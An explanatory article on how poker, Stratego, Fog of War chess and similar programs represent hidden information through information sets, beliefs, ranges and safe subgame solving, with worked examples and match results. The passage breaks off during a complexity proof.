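# How game-playing programs represent hidden information: listing every possibility versus approximate beliefs

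## What must a player work out about what it cannot see?

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, so game theorists call them perfect-information games. A program can play them by looking ahead some number of moves from the current position and choosing the move with the best outcome. It cannot apply this method so directly to poker, because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Poker is an imperfect-information game, as are many board wargames and most strategy video games.

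The *hidden state* is the part of the game that a player cannot see, such as the opponent's cards or the types of the opponent's pieces. A bet that wins against one hand can lose against another, so a player has to judge which hidden states are possible and how likely each one is. That judgment depends on how the opponent plays, which in turn depends on the opponent's similar judgment about what it cannot see.

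### Six games with hidden information

In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards over three rounds. The players bet between deals. A player can fold and give up the pot, call to match the opponent's bet, or raise by almost any amount. Both players see everything except each other's private cards.

Stratego is a wargame on a ten-by-ten board. Under the competition rules given in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the players then take turns moving one piece. Both see every move, but each learns an opposing piece's type only when it fights. Whoever captures the opposing Flag wins.

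Fog of War chess uses the ordinary pieces, but a player sees only their own pieces and the squares onto which those pieces can legally move. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the opponent's king, which the opponent may have unknowingly moved into an attack. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) explains that when an enemy piece blocks a pawn, the pawn's owner learns that the square is occupied but not which piece is there.

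Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI because each hint about a teammate's cards uses a token, and the team has too few tokens to describe every card in full.

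In StarCraft II, a commercial video game, players gather resources, put up buildings and direct armies in real time. Each player sees only the ground near their own units and buildings, and must scout to see the rest. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) lists it among the large real-time games that have driven research on learning under partial observability.

Generals.io is a much lighter game of the same family. Two players spread armies over a grid, moving simultaneously every half second, and try to capture each other's base, the "general". *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) explains that a player sees only their own cells and the eight cells around each, but a public scoreboard shows both sides' total land and total army. A player can use those totals to put an upper limit on the force the opponent could be hiding.

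### Situations that look the same

An *information set* contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart, given everything that player has seen and done. A situation here is the full course of the game so far, including the hidden parts. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the program ReBeL, illustrates the idea with dice. Two players each roll two dice and show one. Suppose the first player shows a 4 and hides a 3, while the second shows a 6 and hides a 5. The second player's information set then has six members, one for each possible value of the first player's hidden die.

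An onlooker who sees only the 4 and the 6 must consider 36 situations, one for each combination of the two hidden dice. All 36 belong to the same *public state*, the sequence of observations that all players share.

There is also the *common-knowledge set*, the smallest set of situations that all players know contains the true one, all know that they all know this, and so on without end. In the dice game it has the same 36 members as the public state, but the two sets can differ. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example in a toy card game whose rules allow only four deals: ace to both players, king to the first and ace to the second, king to both, or queen to both.

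Suppose the first player holds an ace. Only one deal fits, so this player knows that the opponent has an ace too. The opponent, however, does not know whether the first player holds an ace or a king. A first player with a king would in turn have to allow for the opponent holding either card. The first three deals therefore belong to the same common-knowledge set, even though the player with the ace has ruled out two of them. Nobody who holds an ace or a king has to consider the queens, or wonder whether the other player is considering them, so this set contains only three of the four deals in the public state. Schmid notes that the two sets are identical in typical poker variants.

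In other games, the chain of "I think that you think" can have many levels. Zhang and Sandholm show two Fog of War chess positions, both reached after two moves by each side, that look unrelated. They are in the same common-knowledge set because a chain of such reasoning connects them, but that chain needs at least nine levels.

### From possibilities to probabilities

To know how likely each situation in a list of possibilities is, a player needs a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states consistent with what the player has seen. Computing a belief also requires each player's *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each information set.

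Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023), in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, write the calculation in two steps. The probability that play reaches a situation *h* is a product,

P(*h*) = P_chance(*h*) × P_1(*h*) × P_2(*h*),

where the first factor covers the deal and any other random events, and each player's factor multiplies together the probabilities with which that player's policy would have chosen the actions on the way to *h*. The belief in *h* is then P(*h*) divided by the sum of the same product over every situation in the information set.

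A player's own factor cancels out of this division. The player could not tell the situations apart at any earlier point either, so their policy gave the same probabilities in all of them. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) states the corresponding result as a lemma for card games. The probability of a situation is therefore proportional to the chance of the deal times the probability that the opponent's policy would have produced the actions seen.

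For example, suppose you hold a queen, and the opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack. The opponent always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three. If the opponent bets, the king gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the jack a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2/3, gives the king a probability of 3/4 and the jack 1/4. If the opponent had not bet, you would know the card was the jack.

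The deal set only the even starting odds, and the shift from them came from the assumed betting habits. The same bet proves a king if the opponent never bets a jack, and leaves the odds even if the opponent bets every jack. In general, when the opponent bets a jack with probability *q*, the king has probability 1/(1 + *q*). Two observers who watch the same bet but assume different values of *q* will hold different beliefs, even if both calculate correctly.

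Stratego and Fog of War chess have no random deal. The opponent chooses the initial arrangement of pieces in Stratego and every unseen move in Fog of War chess, so the weights in the player's belief depend entirely on the opponent's policy.

In Hanabi, the same rule applies to a teammate. Bard and colleagues describe a player who learns from a hint that one of their cards is red, but not its rank. A sensible partner would have had little reason to use a hint token on that card unless the team could use the card now, so the player can infer that it is safe to play.

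All of this presupposes that somebody knows the policy. Solinas and colleagues assume that it is fixed and that every player knows it. Brown and colleagues start from the same assumption and mention the argument that an adversary would eventually work the policy out over many repeated games. The assumption is convenient for the mathematics but shaky when the opponent is a human, who announces no probabilities. The program then has to assume a policy for the opponent, and its own is the obvious candidate. Sokota and colleagues, for instance, train the belief of their Stratego program Ataraxos on games that it plays against itself.

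### What the opponent believes about you

Suppose each player in the king-or-jack example put one chip into the pot before the deal, you passed with your queen, and the opponent then bet one more chip. These are the stakes of Kuhn poker, a three-card game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised as a model he could analyse completely. Calling costs you one chip and can win three. If the probability that the opponent holds the king is 3/4, calling earns 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 chips on average, the same as folding. If the opponent bet with half of their jacks, that probability would fall to 2/3 and calling would earn a third of a chip on average. Against an opponent who never bluffs, folding is always better.

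Your decision therefore depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which in turn depends on what the opponent thinks you hold. An opponent with a jack knows only that you have a queen or a king. A bluff may make you fold a queen, but not a king. If you always pass with a queen and bet half of your kings, the belief formula, applied from the opponent's position, puts the probability that you hold a king after you pass at one third. If you bet all your kings, that probability is zero and bluffing looks much safer. How you would have played a king therefore affects what you should do with a queen.

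*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which describes one of the first programs to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, calls this recursive reasoning and says it is why a poker situation is hard to analyse in isolation. The paper quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, for whom games were about "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Sokota and colleagues state more formally that the value of a decision depends both on the policies players follow afterwards and on those they used, or would have used in other circumstances, up to that moment.

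One way to stop the regress is to use a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Kuhn poker, the second player's equilibrium policy is to bluff with a jack one third of the time. At that rate, a first player holding the queen does equally well by calling or folding.

Schmid shows that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium policy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. Such a policy may not win as much as possible against a weak opponent. The guarantee also does not carry over to team games like Hanabi, where, as Bard and colleagues point out, a policy's value depends critically on what the teammates do.

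### When the value of an action depends on how often it is played

In chess, a move's strength doesn't depend on how often a player chooses it. In games with hidden information it can, as Brown and colleagues show with a modified form of Rock-Paper-Scissors. The game appeared earlier, as Rock-Paper-Scissors+, in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018). The usual rules apply, except that if either player chooses Scissors, the winner gains two points and the loser loses two. Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and then player 2 chooses. Player 1's points are as follows.

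| Player 1 chooses | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Player 1's average result is *p* − 2*s* against Rock, 2*s* − *r* against Paper, and 2*r* − 2*p* against Scissors. Player 1 is sure not to lose on average only if none of these is negative. That happens only when all three are zero, which means playing Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Both players do this in equilibrium, and each action then has an expected value of zero.

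Suppose that a program plays as player 1 and looks one move ahead, as a chess program would. It evaluates the situation after each of its three choices by the equilibrium value, which is zero each time. Because the values are equal, they give the program no reason to prefer 40-40-20 to always playing Rock, yet an opponent who expects Rock will play Paper and win every time.

The zeros are correct only as long as player 1 keeps to the equilibrium frequencies. If player 1 chooses Scissors half the time, and Rock and Paper a quarter of the time each, player 2's best reply is Rock. Scissors is then worth −2 to player 1, who loses three quarters of a point per game on average. Player 2's information set contains three situations, one for each concealed choice, and player 2's belief over them is player 1's policy. When player 1 changes how often it chooses an action, that belief changes, which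 changes player 2's best reply and therefore the action's value.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos say the one-move lookahead fails because it treats the opponent's policy as fixed. If the opponent always played 40-40-20, player 1 could choose anything and still break even. Bluffing in poker has the same structure. Facebook AI, presenting its six-player poker program Pluribus, explained that an occasional bluff can be effective, but a player who always bluffs becomes predictable and loses money.

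### Preparing a policy and improving it during play

Many programs meet these demands in two stages. Before the game, they compute a *blueprint*, the policy they have before any search at a particular move. During the game, they may *search*, which means computing further to improve the blueprint at the current move. According to Carnegie Mellon University, for example, Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing six copies of itself against one another, used it for the first round of betting, and then searched several moves ahead in later rounds.

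A chess program can search from the current board position without considering how it arose. Schmid explains that a poker program cannot start from just the cards on the table and the size of the pot, because the likelihood of each hidden hand depends on what the players did earlier. ReBeL instead starts its search from a *public belief state*, which combines the public state with a probability for every private situation each player could be in.

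## Why can a poker program list every hand?

In Texas hold'em, the private situations in a public belief state are two-card hands, and there are 52 × 51 ÷ 2 = 1,326 possible hands. A computer can store a probability for each in about ten kilobytes. This list of hands and their probabilities is called a *range*.

A player can shorten the opponent's list by crossing out every hand that contains a card the player can see.

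| Round | Cards you can see | Hands the opponent may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 2 | 1,225 |
| Flop (three shared cards) | 5 | 1,081 |
| Turn (a fourth) | 6 | 1,035 |
| River (a fifth) | 7 | 990 |

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts 1,624,350 ways to deal private cards to two players. The first player can hold any of 1,326 hands, which leaves 1,225 possible hands for the second. Before any shared cards appear, many of the 1,326 hands are interchangeable. For example, the king and queen of hearts are worth exactly as much as the king and queen of spades. Merging such hands leaves 169.

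The whole game of two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, according to Moravčík and colleagues, which makes it comparable in size to Go. Nearly all of that size comes from the betting. By Johanson's count, one player's own cards and the shared cards can be dealt in about 56 billion ways by the river, which leaves a factor of well over 10^140 for the possible betting sequences. But both players see every bet, so they know which sequence has happened so far and only have to guess each other's two cards.

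### What keeps the list short

The dealer gives out the private cards once, and they never change. After that, players only bet, call, check or fold, all in full view. An opponent's action can make some hands more likely than others, but it cannot add hands to the list of possible ones, and a new shared card can only remove them. In Fog of War chess, by contrast, each unseen move can turn one possible position into many.

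The public state is also easy to separate from the private cards. The shared cards determine which hands are possible for either player, and the betting affects only their probabilities. Under the rules of the deal, the two players' hands are linked only because they can't contain the same card. A program can therefore store one range for each player and correct for duplicate cards when it needs to. This takes 2,652 numbers, instead of a table of 1.6 million joint deals.

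Updating a range takes one multiplication per hand. Suppose you hold the seven of clubs and the two of diamonds, and the opponent raises before the flop. Suppose also that the opponent always raises with a pair of aces and raises with any other hand 30% of the time. Six of the 1,225 possible hands are pairs of aces, so their combined probability starts at 0.49%. After the raise, each pair of aces keeps a weight of 1 and each of the other 1,219 hands gets a weight of 0.3. The aces now have a combined probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 0.3 × 1,219), or 1.6%.

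The flop then brings the ace of spades, the nine of hearts and the four of clubs. The program sets the probability of every hand containing one of those cards to zero. That removes 144 hands, including three of the six pairs of aces, and the probability of a pair of aces falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 0.3 × 1,078), or 0.9%. A real policy would have a different raising probability for almost every hand, but the procedure would be the same.

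### Comparing hands at the showdown

If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the better hand wins the pot. A program that plans ahead has to work out how each hand it could hold would do against the opponent's whole range. Once all five shared cards are on the table, each range contains 1,081 hands, because an onlooker can rule out only those five cards. Checking every hand in one range against every hand in the other takes more than a million comparisons, and the program has to repeat them for every betting sequence that ends in a showdown.

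Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid most of this work by sorting the hands from weakest to strongest. The program moves a marker up the list and keeps a running total of the probability of the opposing hands it has passed. Suppose the opponent's range has four hands with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, weakest first. A hand that beats the first two wins with probability 0.5. For a slightly better hand that also beats the third, the program adds 0.3. A second marker separates ties from losses. Each marker passes through the list only once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of hands, not its square. Sorting takes somewhat longer than these passes, but the program does it once, after the last card, and reuses the order at every later showdown.

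If you hold the ace of spades, the opponent cannot have it, but the running total still includes hands that contain it. To correct this, the program subtracts the probability of every opposing hand that contains your first card, then of every one that contains your second. This subtracts the probability of the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The result is exactly the same as comparing every pair of hands, and in Texas hold'em the calculation ran 7.7 times faster.

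Johanson and colleagues wanted this speed to measure *exploitability*, the amount by which a policy falls short of an equilibrium against the opponent best suited to beat it. They studied limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Even at three billion situations per second, visiting every situation in that game would take ten years. They also went through the game one public state at a time. In each public state, the opponent's range is the same whichever hand you hold, except that it can't include your cards, so a single pass covers up to 1,326 hands. With these and other speedups, 72 processors could finish in just over a day. The least exploitable of the 2010 competition programs they tested could lose 13.5 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a strong professional aims to win about five per 100 hands.

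### Treating beliefs as a position on the board

Brown and colleagues explain the public belief state with an imaginary referee. In the original game, two players each receive one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In the altered version, only the referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising for every card they might hold. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds.

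Everyone heard the announcement and saw the action, so they can all use Bayes' rule to reach the same probabilities for both cards. These 104 numbers, 52 for each player, together with the public actions, completely describe the position. A single move in this game is a set of 156 numbers, one for each of three actions with each of 52 cards. Nobody has private information any more, but the game is strategically identical to the original as long as the players in the original know each other's policies.

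In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every public belief state has a unique value. The rest of the game from that state is a complete game that starts with a random deal from the stated probabilities. Suppose this game had two equilibria, one worth 3 points to player 1 and the other worth 2. Player 1's policy from the first would guarantee at least 3 points against any opponent, while player 2's policy from the second would limit player 1 to at most 2. Both guarantees can't hold when these policies play each other, so the two values must be equal.

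The public state has no such value without the probabilities. In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game, the position after player 1's secret choice is worth 0 to player 1 if player 2's belief is 40-40-20, but −1 if player 2 is certain of Rock. A lookahead that uses these values can therefore rate always choosing Rock as worse than mixing the three moves 40-40-20.

### How DeepStack and ReBeL search

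A program cannot try moves one by one, as in chess, when each move consists of 156 continuous numbers. DeepStack and ReBeL instead use versions of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The algorithm repeatedly plays both sides of the game. In each information set, it records how much better each action would have done than its current policy, and it shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. The average of the policies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium.

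To avoid calculating to the end of the hand, the program stops after a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. The network takes the public situation and both players' ranges as input and outputs a value for every hand that either player could hold. The ranges at the edge of the search depend on the policies that lead there, so the program has to run the network again each time CFR changes those policies, whereas a chess program can evaluate a position once and keep the result.

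In DeepStack, this limit on depth cuts the problem at the start of a hand from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Limiting the number of bet sizes cuts it further, to about 10^7 decision points, and one graphics card could solve a problem of that size in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues solved 11 million random poker situations, with random ranges, in advance and trained the main networks on them.

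Brown and colleagues compare training on random ranges to learning Go from stones placed at random, since most random ranges would never occur in play. ReBeL generates its training examples by playing against itself using search, so the ranges come from its own games. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained only on random ranges learned nothing useful, while the self-play version came close to equilibrium. DeepStack avoided this failure partly because its designers used poker knowledge to choose which random situations to generate.

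### Playing safely without the opponent's real range

During self-play, a program chooses both players' policies, so it can calculate both ranges exactly. A real opponent may have played quite differently. The simplest response is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far and to solve the rest of the hand, the *subgame*, from the resulting range. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) calls this unsafe solving and shows how it fails in a small game called Coin Toss.

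Player 1 sees a coin land heads or tails and can sell it or play on. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 can guess the side or forfeit. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right, and wins $1 if the guess is wrong or player 2 forfeits.

Suppose the blueprint has player 1 play on three quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 believes the coin is heads with probability 60%, and the best reply to that belief is always to guess heads. If player 1 expects this, they will sell whenever the coin is heads and play on whenever it is tails, for an average profit of $0.75. If player 2 instead guessed heads a quarter of the time and tails otherwise, player 1 could not average more than zero.

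Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) showed in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* how to solve the subgame without relying on an estimate of the opponent's range. They add a choice at the start that lets the opponent, with each private hand, either enter the subgame or leave and collect a fixed payment. The payment equals the most that hand could have earned against the program's old policy. The starting probabilities come from the deal and the program's own earlier play, not from any guess about how the opponent acted. The program solves the subgame with this choice added, then plays its own strategy from the solution.

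In the blueprint for Coin Toss, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. Against this strategy, player 1 averages $0 by playing on with heads and $0.50 with tails, so these amounts become the fixed payments. If player 2 switched to always guessing heads, player 1 would take the fixed payment with heads and play on with tails, earning $1 instead of $0.50. That gain counts against the policy in the solver's calculation. If player 2 never forfeits, any policy that guesses heads between 50% and 75% of the time ensures that player 1 can't beat the fixed payment by playing on with either coin. Player 2 is then no easier to exploit than before, however often player 1 arrives with each coin.

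The guarantee is only that the new policy will be no worse than the old blueprint, so the blueprint itself satisfies it, even with its pointless forfeits. The best policy, which guesses heads a quarter of the time, doesn't satisfy it because it lets player 1 earn $0.50 with heads. Brown and Sandholm noticed that player 1 has already given up $0.50 by not selling the heads, so player 2 can let player 1 win back that much without making playing on better than selling. Their method, Reach subgame solving, adds such sacrifices to the fixed payments, which makes the best policy acceptable in this example.

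They compared the methods in a simplified poker game with only two betting rounds. In a small version with few bet sizes, unsafe solving reduced the blueprint's exploitability from 0.91 to 0.06 big blinds per 100 hands, while Burch and colleagues' safe method reduced it only to 0.54. In a larger version, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 4.1 to 39.7, while the safe method lowered it to 2.3. A variant of Reach that used estimated payoffs lowered it to 1.0, although estimates weaken the guarantee. Unsafe solving often worked well, but the blueprint's exploitability gave no indication of when it would do badly.

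DeepStack uses a form of the safe method at every decision. It stores its own range and a value for each hand the opponent could hold, but keeps no running estimate of the opponent's range, so it has nothing to update when the opponent acts. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information, uses the same two summaries. Schmid notes that Burch and colleagues first developed the construction to save memory, since a program could discard parts of its policy and rebuild them when needed.

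ReBeL does not use exit payments. Brown and colleagues say that such constraints hurt performance in practice and that earlier competitive programs, including DeepStack, used at least some unsafe search. ReBeL stops CFR at a randomly chosen round and takes its beliefs from that round's policies. The policy from a single round may look exploitable, but the opponent cannot predict which round ReBeL will pick, and the average over all rounds approximates an equilibrium if the value network is accurate.

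### Matches against people and programs

In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 49 big blinds per 100 hands. Only 11 of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands requested, and Moravčík and colleagues found that DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists in the two-player game and won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus prepared a detailed blueprint for the early rounds and solved finer subgames during play in the later ones.

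Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019. According to Facebook AI, it won an average of about five chips per hand against five professionals at a time. With more than two players, following an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, and Carnegie Mellon University says Pluribus's designers gave up theoretical guarantees. In 2020, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, the most successful of Libratus's four opponents, by 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 6.9.

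*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that now serves as the standard opponent. It calculates its policy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. ReBeL had beaten an earlier version of Slumbot by 4.5. In March 2026, the company tested general-purpose language models against its program. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 had lost 136, and a player who always folds loses about 65.

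The language models tried to find the best action for the one hand they held and did not seem to reason about ranges. GPT-5.3, for instance, re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could infer from a re-raise that its hand was very strong. A program that calculates a policy for its whole range can also re-raise with enough weaker hands to hide that information.

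### What "exact" leaves out

A program can list every hand and still leave out most possible bets. A player with 20,000 chips can bet almost any whole number of them. DeepStack's search covers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction voids their proof that the program approaches equilibrium. ReBeL uses at most nine actions, and if the opponent makes a different bet, it adds that bet to the subgame and solves again. Earlier programs usually rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest one they had already analyzed, such as treating $101 as $100.

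Older programs also grouped hands, which discarded information about their own cards. On the flop there are 1,286,792 distinct combinations of private and shared cards, counting those that differ only by a swap of suits as one. Brown and Sandholm tested blueprint strategies that sorted these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups and played every hand in a group the same way. Moravčík and colleagues cite tests in which four programs that used such simplifications could lose more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. DeepStack still grouped hands into 1,000 clusters for its value network, but it used the actual cards when choosing an action.

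The probabilities themselves, as in the king-or-jack example, are exact only for an assumed policy.

### Four and five private cards

In Omaha, each player gets four private cards. There are 270,725 such hands, 204 times as many as in hold'em, and about 53 billion joint deals for two players. A value network that took both players' full ranges would need 541,450 probabilities as input. The showdown method still works, but the correction for duplicate cards has 15 terms instead of three, because the program must account for every combination of one to four shared cards. Software can still handle the game in some form. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, July 2026) reported that the company's program could solve two-player pot-limit Omaha from the first bet to the river, with a five-card version still to come.

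Five-card draw starts with 2,598,960 possible hands, almost two thousand times as many as hold'em. Unlike in hold'em, private cards can also change, because players can exchange cards after a round of betting. The opponent sees how many cards a player exchanges but not which ones. Players remember their discards, so they know the opponent cannot hold those cards. A player who exchanges three cards could have started with any of the 2,598,960 hands, thrown away three cards in 10 ways and drawn replacements in 16,215 ways. An exact range covering all these combinations would need about 420 billion entries.

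## When does listing every possibility stop working?

Before a game of Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on 40 squares. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) lists them by type: eight Scouts, six Bombs, five Miners, four each of Sergeants, Lieutenants and Captains, three Majors, two Colonels, and one each of the General, Marshal, Spy and Flag.

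If all 40 pieces were different, a player could arrange them in 40! ways (40 × 39 × 38 and so on down to 1), or about 8.2 × 10^47. But swapping two Scouts leaves the setup unchanged. The eight Scouts can trade places in 8! = 40,320 ways, so dividing by 8! corrects for them. The same correction for the other types gives

40! ÷ (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

In Stratego, each player can arrange their pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. A computer that listed a billion of these setups per second would need about 45 million billion years to list them all. The number of combinations for both players is the square of this, or about 2 × 10^66. Perolat and colleagues give 10^66 as the number of setups for each player, but based on their list of pieces, it is the number for both players together.

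The list shrinks slowly as play continues. An opposing piece that moves cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, so it must be one of the other 33 of the 40 pieces. That lowers the count only from 1.4 × 10^33 to 1.2 × 10^33. If a fight reveals that a piece is a Miner, the original count falls by a factor of eight.

### What the large numbers count

Sokota and colleagues give similarly large figures for Hanabi and for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two allied peasants. These figures count all the ways to deal cards to everyone. A single player has far fewer possibilities to consider because they can see some of the cards.

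| Game | What the figure counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em | One player's information set before the flop | 1,225 |
| Two-player hold'em | Common-knowledge set before the flop | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | One player's information set, at its largest | at least 2 × 10^9 |
| Fog of War chess | Common-knowledge set, at its largest | at least 4 × 10^18 |
| Dou dizhu | Deals to all three players | over 3 × 10^24 |
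| Five-player Hanabi | Deals to all five players | over 5 × 10^27 |
| Stratego | One player's information set before the first move | 1.4 × 10^33 |
| Stratego | Common-knowledge set before the first move | 2 × 10^66 |

In dou dizhu, the landlord holds 20 of the 54 cards, and the other 34 can be split between the peasants in about 2.3 billion ways. In five-player Hanabi, a player's own hand has four cards, each of one of 25 kinds, so there are at most 25^4 = 390,625 possible hands, leaving aside the order of the deck.

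The totals also depend on the counting method, and Sokota and colleagues do not explain theirs. The upper limit that Solinas and colleagues give for card games counts the same cards dealt in a different order as a different deal. Counted that way, two-player hold'em has 6.5 million joint deals instead of 1.6 million. They also report that Oh Hell, a card game in which players predict how many rounds they will win, can have more than 10^61 possible histories in one public state with a full deck.

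The number of possible states in a game is a poor guide to how much information is hidden from the players. Perolat and colleagues estimate that Stratego has 10^535 possible states and Go has 10^360, but Go has no hidden information.

### Moves that the opponent cannot see

In Stratego, the list of possible arrangements is longest at the start and can only shrink, because the pieces never change type and both players see every move. In Fog of War chess, both players know the starting arrangement, so the list begins with a single position and grows as the opponent makes unseen moves.

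White has 20 legal first moves, none of which puts a piece where Black can see it, so Black has 20 positions to consider before moving. From each of those, White has roughly 20 to 30 second moves, so the list can soon reach several hundred. Spotting an enemy piece rules out every position in which that piece stands elsewhere. According to Zhang and Sandholm, a player's information set can go from hundreds of positions to millions and back to hundreds within a few moves.

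The list of possible positions can become very large. In a chess game with hidden pieces, for example, both sides might first advance all eight pawns two squares. The pawns then face each other across the middle of the board, and neither player can see past the opponent's pawns. Each player has three rows, or 24 squares, behind their own pawns in which to rearrange their other eight pieces.

A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, so there are 12 places for one bishop and 12 for the other. The king, queen, two knights and two rooks share the remaining 22 squares. Swapping the two knights changes nothing, and neither does swapping the two rooks, so the calculation divides by two twice:

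12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.9 × 10^9.

Each player knows their own arrangement but not their opponent's, which could be any of about two billion. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two players' arrangements, or about 4 × 10^18 positions. At a billion positions per second, a computer would take more than a century to list them all.

Both results are lower limits, since some other type of position might allow more. They also cover only where the pieces stand, and counting every order of moves that could have led there would give much larger numbers.

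Real games rarely come close to these sizes, because both players try to find out where the other's pieces are. Over 1,000 games at five seconds per move, Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro had an average of 17,264 possible positions to consider. Obscuro keeps the complete list throughout the game, and the list usually has no more than a million entries. The five seconds do not include the time needed to produce the list.

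### Nine steps between two positions

Obscuro's list covers only the positions that one player considers possible. Programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL must also allow for what the opponent considers possible, what the opponent thinks the program considers possible, and so on. This adds few possibilities in hold'em, but in Fog of War chess it can add positions very different from the one on the board.

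Zhang and Sandholm, for example, connect two positions by a nine-level chain. In the first, White has moved knights to c3 and h3, and Black has moved pawns to g5 and d5. In the second, White has moved a knight to f3 and a pawn to h3, and Black has moved a pawn to e5 and the queen to h4.

In the first position, White knows where every piece is, because the knights attack both of the pawns that have moved. Black can see the knight on h3, because a bishop could capture it, but not the one on c3. As far as Black knows, White may have left that knight on its starting square and moved the pawn on the left edge one square instead.

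If White had done that, White would see the pawn on g5 but not the one on d5, and would have to consider that Black's other move might have been a pawn to e5. This gives a chain of two steps, each linking positions that one of the players cannot tell apart. White knows that the pawn is on d5 but cannot assume that Black knows this.

Zhang and Sandholm confirmed by computer search that the shortest chain between their two positions has nine steps. If the first position is on the board, everyone knows that the second is not, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on up to eight repetitions of "everyone knows". With nine repetitions, the statement is false. They also found one pair of positions ten steps apart after two moves each, and no connected pair further apart.

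Programs that solve for the whole common-knowledge set would have to trace all such chains before planning. Zhang and Sandholm add that there may be no quick way even to test whether two positions belong to the same set. In the worst case, a program might have to list the set to find out.

### Why six-player poker is still manageable

A program can sometimes keep exact beliefs even when the common-knowledge set is huge. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em, where the private cards can be dealt in about 1.5 × 10^18 ways, close to the figure for Fog of War chess.

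As in the two-player game, a program can keep a separate list of 1,326 hands for each player and correct for duplicate cards. Zhang and Sandholm say that Pluribus would not have been feasible without calculations that use this structure.

Stratego setups separate even more cleanly, because one player's arrangement doesn't restrict the other's. A program could replace the list of 2 × 10^66 combinations with one list per player, but each would still have 1.4 × 10^33 entries. Fog of War chess has shorter lists, but a program generally cannot keep White's possible arrangements in one list and Black's in another, because what each player has seen depends on where both sides' pieces stood after every earlier move.

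### Finding even one possibility

A program that cannot list every possibility might instead look for a few that fit what it has seen. Solinas and colleagues show that in some games even finding one is intractable. They study this for public states, but they show in an appendix that working from one player's information set is equally hard in general.

The proof uses an artificial game. Player 1 secretly sets each of *m* switches to on or off. After every later move, the game reveals a randomly chosen true statement about three of the switches, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Player 2 sees these statements and wants to find a setting of all the switches that makes every statement true.

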